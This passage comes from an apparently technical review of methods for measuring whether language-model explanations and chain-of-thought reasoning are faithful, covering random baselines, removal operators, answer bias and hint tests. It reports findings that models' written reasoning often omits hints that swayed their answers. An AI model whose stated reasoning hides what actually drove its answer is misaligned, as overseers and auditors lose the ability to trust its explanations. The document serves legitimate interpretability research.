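ICE counts a win only if the rationale scores strictly higher than a random set, so ties count against the rationale. This matters most for biased classifiers, which may assign nearly every subset of a text to the default class with about the same probability. Suppose a rationale for a harmless comment beats 10 random sets, loses to 10 and ties with 30. It does as well as random words, but its win rate is 20%, which ICE would label anti-faithful. Counting each tie as half a win would give 50%.

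Ties also arise in very short texts. If each word in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is one token, there are only ten possible pairs, so about one random pair in ten will be the rationale itself. Even the best pair would have an average win rate of about 90%.

If a model's outputs are not exactly equal, differences too small to matter can decide the result. A rationale that scores 0.9712 against 0.9709 counts as a win, just like one that scores 0.90 against 0.10. When such small differences are random, the win rate will be close to 50%, but when they are consistent, they can push it close to 0% or 100%.

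ICE's tests of different prompts include a possible example. With one prompt for e-SNLI's sentence pairs, GPT-2 was 31% accurate, with an average confidence of 88.9%. A model that gave every pair the same answer would be right about a third of the time, so GPT-2 may have been doing nearly that. Yet attention had a win rate of 95.5% and gradients 24.0%. The effect size divides the underlying differences by the spread of the random scores, so it cannot show whether those differences were large. Reporting the average difference in probability next to the win rate would show their size.

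### When random words are good enough

A model with plenty of redundant evidence makes random sets hard to beat. Suppose that a film review has 50 words and the rationale contains ten of them. If the model relies on a single word, only 20% of random ten-word sets will contain it. If the review has ten words of praise and any one of them is enough for a confident prediction, 92% of random sets will contain at least one:

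$$1 - \binom{40}{10} \bigg/ \binom{50}{10} = 0.92$$

A perfect rationale clearly beats the other 80% of random sets in the first case but only 8% in the second. If tiny fluctuations split the remaining comparisons evenly, the win rates are 90% and 54%. ICE would classify the second rationale as near-random, even though it consists of exactly the words the model uses.

Redundancy also occurs in the reasoning that language models write before they answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence of this reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. The model Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of school maths problems when it wrote out its steps and 2% when it answered directly, but deleting a single sentence changed only about 1% of its answers. An explanation that picked out one sentence would therefore have had little chance of scoring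 better than one chosen at random.

### Explanations that lose to random words

The main ICE experiments covered 56 combinations of seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, four English datasets (SST-2, IMDB, e-SNLI and AG News) and two attribution methods, attention and gradients. When the researchers deleted the words outside the rationale, the win rate was below 50% in 18 combinations, 14 of which used gradients.

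For the phrase "gorgeous, witty, seductive", gradients on Llama 3.1 selected the word "a" and none of the adjectives. The win rate was 0%. A raw sufficiency score would not have shown whether random words could do better.

The 18 cases are not equally convincing. Nine of the win rates were between 45% and 50%, close enough to chance that sampling error or ties could explain them. The lowest, 29.5% for gradients with GPT-2 on e-SNLI, is much harder to explain this way. But gradients also had the highest win rate of all, 97.2% for Llama 3.1 on the same dataset, so the method does not always fail.

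The wording of the prompt also affects the win rate. For GPT-2 on SST-2, attention's win rate ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts. On French reviews, ICE's main results give GPT-2's attention rationales a win rate of 15.8%, but its test of different rationale lengths gives 49.0% at the same 20% length. The two figures may come from different prompts or samples, and neither deserves much weight.

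The test requires about 50 times as much computation as a single score. Testing one model on one dataset took about 15 minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics card, which is manageable for models of this size. Basu and Chakraborty have not validated a version that needs less computation for token rationales in models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### Different removal operators

Random baselines do not make the choice of removal operator irrelevant. Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with retrieval infill, which replaces the words outside the rationale with tokens from other texts in the dataset. It keeps the text at its original length, and a blacklist filters out tokens that would give away a label. These are some of the win rates for attention:

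| Model and dataset | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Mistral, AG News | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention scores 44 percentage points lower under retrieval infill than under deletion, enough to change which method looks better. Attention is slightly ahead of gradients under deletion (86.4% against 83.7%) but far behind under retrieval infill (42.6% against 83.4%).

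Each operator has weaknesses. Deleting 80% of a long film review leaves a list of fragments, which may be why most models had higher win rates with infill on IMDB. Infill can introduce new evidence. On e-SNLI, for example, words from unrelated sentence pairs could create contradictions that were not in the original. The blacklist was also incomplete. It blocked no words for AG News, although topic words such as those for sport or business can reveal the class. In a check of 490 texts, 3.7% contained label-related tokens that the blacklist had missed. Their win rates differed from those of the other texts by 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

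Switching operators moved attention's win rate across the 55% threshold between near-random and weakly faithful in five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Based on the published win rates, the count would be three with a 50% threshold and six with a 60% threshold.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two operators and treating agreement between them as strong evidence, but they offer little support for this. In the four cases they examined where gradients had picked an obviously irrelevant word, both operators gave a win rate of 0%. They also cite "genuinely faithful" explanations on which the operators agreed, but the evidence of faithfulness is the high win rate itself. Two operators can also share a flaw, for example if the model leans towards one class whenever a text is incoherent.

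Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that the choice of operator also affects rankings of explanation methods for images. They tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 by replacing the most important pixels first and measuring how fast the model's output fell. The ranking changed greatly depending on whether they replaced pixels with zeros, averages, noise or something else.

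They also proved that this can happen in a linear model, where strange reactions to unfamiliar images can't be the cause. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight and value of 1. Setting them to zero changes the output by 0.3 and 1.0 respectively, so the second pixel matters more. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first pixel matters more. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input are optimal when pixels are set to zero, while methods that use the gradient alone are optimal when noise is added.

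Subtracting a random baseline would not settle which ranking is right, because all methods share the same baseline under a given operator. Picard and colleagues also found no ideal replacement among existing ones. Those that removed information well made images unlike the training data, and for most of them the model confidently predicted a class even when the replacement covered the whole image.

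### Damage that any removal causes

A rationale's comprehensiveness can be high because deleting any words damages the text. Suppose a model gives its prediction a probability of 0.95 on the full text and 0.25 after the rationale is deleted, for a comprehensiveness of 0.70. If deleting the same number of random words lowers the probability to 0.27 on average, random words have a comprehensiveness of 0.68, and only 0.02 of the rationale's score depends on which words were chosen.

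Basu and Chakraborty looked for this effect in written reasoning, using ten frontier models, six tasks and two metrics, or 120 settings in total. They counted a raw ERASER-style score as positive from 0.5 upwards and a win rate as positive from 55%. The two verdicts differed in 53 settings (44%), and in 49 of those (92%) the raw score was positive and the win rate was not. These are some of the results for comprehensiveness:

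| Model and task | Raw score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, commonsense questions | 0.95 | 19% |
| Llama 70B, film reviews | 0.86 | 20% |
| Qwen 32B, school maths | 0.97 | 42% |
| Gemini 3, school maths | 0.73 | 56% |
| Grok 4, medical questions | 0.48 | 51% |

A stricter cut-off for the raw score would not fix the disagreement. Any cut-off that rejected the first three rows would also reject Gemini 3, the only one of the five that passes the random comparison. But Gemini 3 passes by one point, so its result also depends on the cut-off for the win rate.

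Ties may exaggerate the disagreement. The procedure removes reasoning steps and asks the model for a new answer. If the score records only whether the answer changed, most comparisons will be ties. For example, if removing the selected steps changes 95% of answers, and removing random steps independently does the same, the selected steps win only 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5%, of comparisons, even though they are no worse than the random ones. The results support the claim that high raw scores can come from general damage, but a win rate of 19% doesn't prove that the explanation chose worse steps than random selection would.

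Random baselines are useful even without a significance test, because chance level is not always zero. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measures how well selected sentences preserve a model's output, then subtracts how well the remaining sentences preserve it. Random selections scored below zero, which would make sense if they were short, since the remaining sentences would usually contain more of the information. A method that scores zero could therefore be better than chance.

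### Testing the metrics themselves

Random explanations can also test a metric. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a metric scores a more faithful explanation higher than a less faithful one. They paired real attributions with random ones, 8,000 pairs for each model and dataset, and assumed that the real ones were more faithful. These are the averages over three datasets:

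| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Share of tokens removed before the prediction flips | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top token flips the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last metric does so badly because removing one token rarely flips a prediction, so most pairs tie. Class bias also affects flips. Chan and colleagues point out that a flip is less likely if the model predicts the same class for an empty input as for the original input.

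Sufficiency and comprehensiveness perform well, and Chan and colleagues recommend them. However, some of the attributions had a built-in advantage. One method scored each word by how much the predicted probability dropped when that word was removed, which is nearly what comprehensiveness measures. Zhao and Aletras later got rates below 40% using normalised and clipped versions of the two metrics.

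The assumption that real attributions beat random ones may also not always hold. Chan and colleagues prove that if it is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the measured diagnosticity is within ε of the true one. If ε is 20%, for example, a measured value of 77% means the true value could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. In ICE, 18 combinations fell below 50%, which suggests that ε may not be small for some models and methods, although ICE tested different models.

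Researchers can avoid the assumption by building cases where they know the right explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this for explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences. They gave one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions research is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

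None of the seven metrics tested had a diagnosticity significantly above 0.50, the rate for guessing, in all eight combinations of two models and four tasks. The most reliable metric checks whether the answer stays the same when the model's reasoning is paraphrased. It scored above 0.50 in every combination, but significantly so in only five, and never exceeded 0.61. Another metric replaces the reasoning with dots and measures the effect on the answer. On fact-checking questions it scored 0.82 for Qwen 2.5 but 0.28 for Gemma 2, so a metric that works well on one model may not work on another.

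Ties again explain the most extreme results. When the dots metric recorded only whether the answer changed, its diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 was 0.008, because both explanations in a pair usually got the same score. Using changes in probability instead raised it to 0.82. A value near zero therefore means that the metric usually gave both explanations the same score, while a value of 0.28 means that it usually gave the wrong one a higher score.

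The known answers are reliable only if the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did for fact-checking, but did so less than half the time for a task about capital cities, where the edits contradicted well-known facts. Low diagnosticity on that task may be due to the edits.

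A metric can also reliably distinguish two models but rank them in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several metrics for written reasoning on two models whose order it had predicted from a separate criterion. The models' scores differed significantly on every metric, but one metric, based on blocking the model's attention, reversed the predicted order.

Planting a rule gives more direct control over the right answer. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* built 86 cases in which the instructions told a model to classify a routine medical note as "immediate", the highest of three urgency levels, if it contained code words such as "velvet". Without the rule, the model gave that class a probability below 0.02, so the code words must be responsible for the prediction. Some rules required two words together, and others accepted any one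 of several.

The study used these cases to test attribution methods and concluded that SHAP needed to work in log-odds to recover such combinations. The same cases could test sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If either of two code words is enough, a rationale with only one of them should have high sufficiency and almost no comprehensiveness. Researchers would know in advance that this rationale includes one real cause and omits the other.

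## Answer bias in tests of written reasoning

A language model can also explain its answer in writing. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. This often improves the answer, and the reasoning reads like an explanation of it. To test whether the explanation is faithful, researchers remove or alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Answer bias distorts this test much as class bias distorts sufficiency.

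### The same-answer measure

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes when its answer is already settled. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test they cut its reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. When asked for 24% of 30%, the model correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model arrived at 6% and chose the option "4.67%", so its answer evidently depended on what it had written.

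The model's dependence on its reasoning varied widely. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a cheaper measure that needs only two answers per question:

$$\text{Same} = \text{share of questions with the same answer with and without reasoning}$$

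This measure is the flip version of comprehensiveness, applied to the whole reasoning text and with the scale reversed, so a high value counts as unfaithful. It predicted the results of the two slower tests well.

Across models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the share of unchanged answers fell until about 13 billion parameters and then rose. Lanham and colleagues suspected that small models can't make use of reasoning and large ones don't need it. They suggested that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. They acknowledged that they had no independent way of knowing how the models really reached their answers.

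### Models that prefer a letter

A model can repeat its answer simply because it likes a certain letter. Suppose that a model ignores the question and its own reasoning, and picks "A" 85% of the time and each of three other letters 5% of the time. Two independent picks agree with a probability of

$$0.85^2 + 3 \times 0.05^2 = 0.73$$

A model that picks all four letters equally often, whatever its reasoning, gives the same answer twice only 25% of the time. A model that strongly favours one letter repeats its answer more often, so it looks much less faithful, even though the reasoning is equally irrelevant in both models.

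Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, cite the content-free label bias of "Calibrate Before Use" as a reason to expect such preferences. They ask the model each question twice without reasoning, the second time with the answer options shuffled, and count how often it picks the same letter. They then divide by this rate:

$$\text{Normalised unfaithfulness} = \frac{\text{Same}}{\text{share of questions with the same letter after shuffling}}$$

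They tested three families of open models on the same eight benchmarks: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion), and Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion). Before the correction, Pythia showed a V-shaped curve like the one Lanham and colleagues had found, but with its lowest point at 1 billion parameters. The correction largely flattened the curve.

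Bentham and colleagues also list results for each benchmark with the options in different orders. Averaged over the eight benchmarks, Pythia gave the same answer with and without reasoning this often:

| Parameters | Original order | Shuffled, but the same order both times | A different order each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 98% | 99% | 23% |
| 160 million | 82% | 99% | 23% |
| 410 million | 88% | 85% | 25% |
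| 1 billion | 24% | 36% | 24% |
| 1.4 billion | 29% | 32% | 26% |
| 2.8 billion | 30% | 29% | 25% |

When the options moved between the two questions, every model's score fell to about chance. The small models' high scores therefore came from repeating the same letter. Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, confirm this. The correct answer in the original file is always "A", and the smallest Pythia model scored 100% without reasoning. Shuffling the options reduced its score to 26%.

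The right-hand side of the V is also doubtful. In these averages, the rate rises again after 1 billion parameters only with the original order. Pythia's accuracy on shuffled questions stayed close to chance at every size, so its larger models had not become capable enough to answer without reasoning.

A letter preference can also make reasoning look more influential than it is. With TruthfulQA's answer options in their original order, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model picked "A" for 10% of questions without reasoning and 61% with it. Only 14% of its answers stayed the same, a result that would count as highly faithful. But with shuffled options its accuracy was 24% without reasoning and 21% with it, so the reasoning had apparently changed which letter it favoured without helping it answer. The correction doesn't account for this, because the denominator comes only from answers without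 reasoning. A model that always picks "A" without reasoning and "B" with it would get a normalised unfaithfulness of 0 / 1 = 0, the best possible score.

### What the denominator does to capable models

For a model that answers correctly, shuffling has a different effect. If the right option moves from "B" to "D", the model's letter should move with it. With four options, the right one lands on its old letter about a quarter of the time, so a perfect model has a denominator of 0.25. These invented models show the consequences, assuming that correct answers are spread evenly over the letters:

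| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Same answer | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks "A" | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Knows half the answers, guesses the rest | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Always right, with or without reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Always right with reasoning, guesses without it | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

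The correction correctly treats the first two models alike. But the model that always picks "A" keeps its score of 1, and it looks more faithful than before only because capable models now score up to 4. The score is also no longer a proportion, and its maximum depends on the number of options.

In the first four rows, normalised unfaithfulness is exactly four times the accuracy. This helps to explain why Bentham and colleagues found that a straight line fits the relationship between unfaithfulness and accuracy much better after the correction. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, rose from 0.025 to 0.740. Before the correction, models that repeat a letter combine low accuracy with a high unfaithfulness score, which weakens the fit. Dividing by the denominator moves them onto the line.

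The correlation isn't purely an effect of the arithmetic, however. The model in the last row depends completely on its reasoning and lies far from the line. If many of the tested models had been like it, R² would have been lower. Reasoning seldom helped these models much, as Llama 2's results on ARC-Easy, one of the science sets, illustrate:

| Llama 2 | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Same answer | Lowest possible value of "same answer" |
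|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 76.0% | 72.4% | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| 13B | 84.6% | 83.9% | 83.7% | 68.4% |
| 70B | 93.1% | 90.9% | 91.1% | 84.0% |

The last column follows from the two accuracies. A model that answers a question correctly both with and without reasoning gives the same answer both times. The 70B model was wrong on 6.9% of questions without reasoning and on 9.1% with it, so it must have been right both times on at least 84.0%. The 13B model gave the same answer both times on 83.7%. The 70B model therefore had to look less faithful than the 13B model, whatever part its reasoning played.

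Bentham and colleagues plot the denominators but don't tabulate them. A model that is right more than 90% of the time should choose the same letter on roughly a quarter of questions after the answer options are shuffled, which would make the 70B model's normalised score about 0.91 / 0.25 = 3.6. The smallest Pythia model nearly always repeats its letter, so it should score about 1.

They also tried comparing the answers with and without reasoning while putting the options in a different order each time. This gives a score of 0.25 for a model that always picks "A" or guesses randomly, and 1 for a perfect model, so it avoids scores above 1. The correlation with accuracy was even stronger (R² = 0.862). They preferred the division because the alternative changes both the order of the options and the presence of reasoning.

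Some of the FLAN-T5 results look wrong. Three models, ranging from 77 million to 11.3 billion parameters, have identical figures on ARC-Easy in the original order, so the FLAN-T5 results are weak evidence about the effect of size. For Llama 2, unfaithfulness rose with size both before and after the correction.

Bentham and colleagues conclude that the measure is a poor guide to faithfulness, because a more accurate model's reasoning isn't necessarily less faithful. They suggest the measure may fail for capable models because such a model may have stored the knowledge contained in its reasoning steps, and may use it even without writing the steps down. Its written reasoning could then accurately describe how it reached the answer, even though deleting the text doesn't change the answer.

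### Explanations that help to predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, leave the explanation intact and ask whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar question from the same dataset, about a patient who differs in one or two features.
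3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first question and answer and predicts the first model's answer to the similar question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the similar question, which reveals whether the predictions were right.

They call the result normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without explanation}}{1 - \text{accuracy without explanation}}$$

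The numerator is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. An NSG of 0 means the explanations didn't help, 1 means they made every prediction correct, and a negative value means they made the predictor less accurate.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Every question had two possible answers. Qwen 3 32B's explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors from 71.2% to 81.4%, removing 35.6% of their errors. NSG ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models.

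The denominator again affects comparisons between models, because a predictable model leaves fewer errors to remove:

| Invented model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Less predictable | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

If, in 1,000 predictions for each of two models, the first model's explanations remove 40 of 100 errors and the second's remove 80 of 400, the second set removes twice as many errors but gets half the score. Similarly, Gemini 3 Pro's explanations improved prediction accuracy by 8.1 percentage points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 7.8, yet Flash had the higher NSG (30.8% against 28.4%) because its answers were easier to predict without explanations.

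Both numbers are valid. The gain measures how much an explanation helps in practice, while NSG allows for the possibility that, when a model is predictable, the remaining prediction errors may be the hardest to correct. As with small null differences, a denominator close to zero makes NSG unstable, so papers should report both accuracies alongside it.

### What the predictor knows beforehand

Whether a biased model counts as predictable depends on what the predictor knows about it. Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model in the study, gave the same answer to nearly every question in a dataset. A predictor that knew this could have predicted its answers almost perfectly. But the predictors saw only one earlier answer. They were right 65.7% of the time without explanations and 69.5% with them. The model's NSG of 11%, the lowest of any model, seems fair because its explanations evidently didn't reveal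 the simplest and most important pattern in its answers.

Mayne and colleagues also tried a baseline in which the predictor saw neither the explanation nor the model's earlier answer. On this baseline, Qwen 3 0.6B had the largest gain in its family instead of the smallest. If a model nearly always repeats itself, its earlier answer alone is a strong predictor of its next one, and this baseline wrongly counts that predictive value as part of the explanation's gain. The standard baseline, which includes the earlier answer, is therefore better for judging explanations. A stricter baseline would also show the predictor how often the model gives each answer, so that the gain would reflect only information beyond the model's overall bias.

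Such a baseline might lower the scores of other models too, because predictors expected too much change. When a model's answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly expected a different one 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Mayne and colleagues count this improvement as evidence that explanations correct the predictors' errors. However, telling the predictors that the model rarely changes its answer might have corrected some of the same errors without explaining anything.

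A control experiment shows how much of the benefit is specific to the model's own explanation. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. This is similar in spirit to ICE's comparison with random words, but the substitute is much harder to beat. The results are averages for the three best models in each family:

| Model family | NSG, own explanations | NSG, another model's explanations |
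|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and the differences were statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage is only 5% to 12% of the total NSG, so an outsider's explanation would have achieved most of the score. That part of the score still has some value, because two models that agree on a diagnosis may well have relied on the same symptoms, in which case the outsider's explanation is partly true of both.

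NSG also depends on how good the predictor is. Averaged over the models, explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's prediction accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. On a smaller sample, they raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. The predictors mostly agreed on which models had the best explanations, so the rankings are more reliable than the percentages.

Some models also give different answers when asked the same question again, which limits how well anyone can predict them. Mayne and colleagues estimate that NSG could reach at most 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The two models have almost the same NSG (35.6% and 34.9%), but Qwen's is 46% of its limit and Gemma's is 38%.

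### Tests that contradict each other

The best-known evidence that written reasoning can be unfaithful comes from tests that use hints. Researchers add a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a question and look at cases where the model switches to B. If the model's reasoning doesn't mention the professor, they count the reasoning as unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions. It judged at least 80% of the reasoning unfaithful in every setting. They then applied two other tests to the reasoning that had failed:

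- The first replaces the reasoning with three dots and counts it as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings more than 20% passed, and in one setting 60% did. In later experiments with larger models, up to 72% passed.
- The second trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, then asks for an answer without any written reasoning. If forgetting a step changes the answer, the reasoning counts as faithful. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the eligible cases passed in every setting.

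The forgetting test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. The same-answer measure treats these cases as post-hoc, so every pass on the forgetting test contradicts that measure as well as the hint test. Bentham and colleagues' suggestion could explain the contradiction. If a model has stored the knowledge behind a step, deleting that knowledge has an effect even though deleting the written step does not.

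The test that replaces reasoning with dots is open to answer bias. If a model answers "A" by default when it sees dots, its reasoning passes when the hinted answer was "C" and fails when it was "A". Zaman and Srivastava chose the hinted letters at random, which helps with average scores but not with the result for a single question.

They argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't mention everything that influenced an answer. When they sampled the reasoning repeatedly, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If every attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts would give

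$$1 - 0.87^{16} = 0.89$$

and a user who reads a single attempt would still usually miss the hint. For hints in the form of metadata or black squares next to an option, more attempts made little difference in these smaller models.

Another of their experiments is more convincing. They took reasoning that the model had written after seeing a hint and inserted it into the same question without the hint. The probability of the hinted answer rose, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. The text therefore carried some of the hint's influence and wasn't merely a justification added afterwards. However, the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%. Their conclusions didn't change when they repeated the tests with dots and forgetting on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

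The title of their paper answers an earlier version of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. In the new version, Barez and colleagues acknowledge the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but maintain that any notable amount of it is dangerous. They report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hinted answer only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In their view, faithful reasoning has to meet four conditions:

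- Each step matters to the conclusion.
- The conclusion depends on the reasoning.
- The reasoning discloses every critical cause.
- The reasoning is sound.

The disagreement is partly about the third condition. Zaman and Srivastava would call reasoning that leaves out a decisive hint incomplete, and Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful. The stricter definition is more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model considered an applicant's race, because the auditor is worried about just such an omission. But that definition doesn't justify concluding that the steps the model wrote had no influence.

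Training models to do well on a test doesn't resolve the disagreement either. Sun optimised models for individual measures of faithful reasoning and found that the improvements may not carry over to other measures. Sun recommends using the measures together because they capture different aspects of faithfulness.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that tests based on altering the input don't suit explanations that language models write about themselves. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, react to details such as a missing comma, and answer from stored knowledge when the relevant words have been removed. The first problem affects the same-answer measure. If a model picks one option 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly among three others, two identical runs agree only 65% of the time, so 35% of answers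 would change even if the reasoning had no effect. Researchers can measure this by asking each question twice without reasoning and keeping the options in the same order.

Human judgements offer another check, and they reveal a further connection with accuracy. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used about 1,300 pieces of reasoning that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The annotators had judged 45% of the reasoning behind wrong answers unfaithful, but only 14% of the reasoning behind right answers. The researchers then measured how well various signals identified the unfaithful cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

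| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| A language model acting as judge | 0.771 |
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.697 |
| Number of reasoning steps | 0.575 |
| Effect of removing single steps | 0.349 |

The last signal, like the same-answer measure, is based on the assumption that reasoning is faithful if removing parts of it changes the answer. Its score was well below 0.5, so it tended to give higher ratings to reasoning that the annotators had called unfaithful. Its score was slightly lower (0.333) among correct answers alone. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem recovers the answer after losing a step, while a model that is only justifying an answer may not.

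The annotators could also be wrong. They couldn't see what happened inside the models, and Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings of faithfulness applies to them. Knowing that an answer was wrong may also have made its reasoning look worse to them. Angdembay and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases where a hint had changed the answer without appearing in the reasoning, so the labels came from an experiment rather than the annotators. The step-removal measure's scores were in the wrong direction on these cases too.
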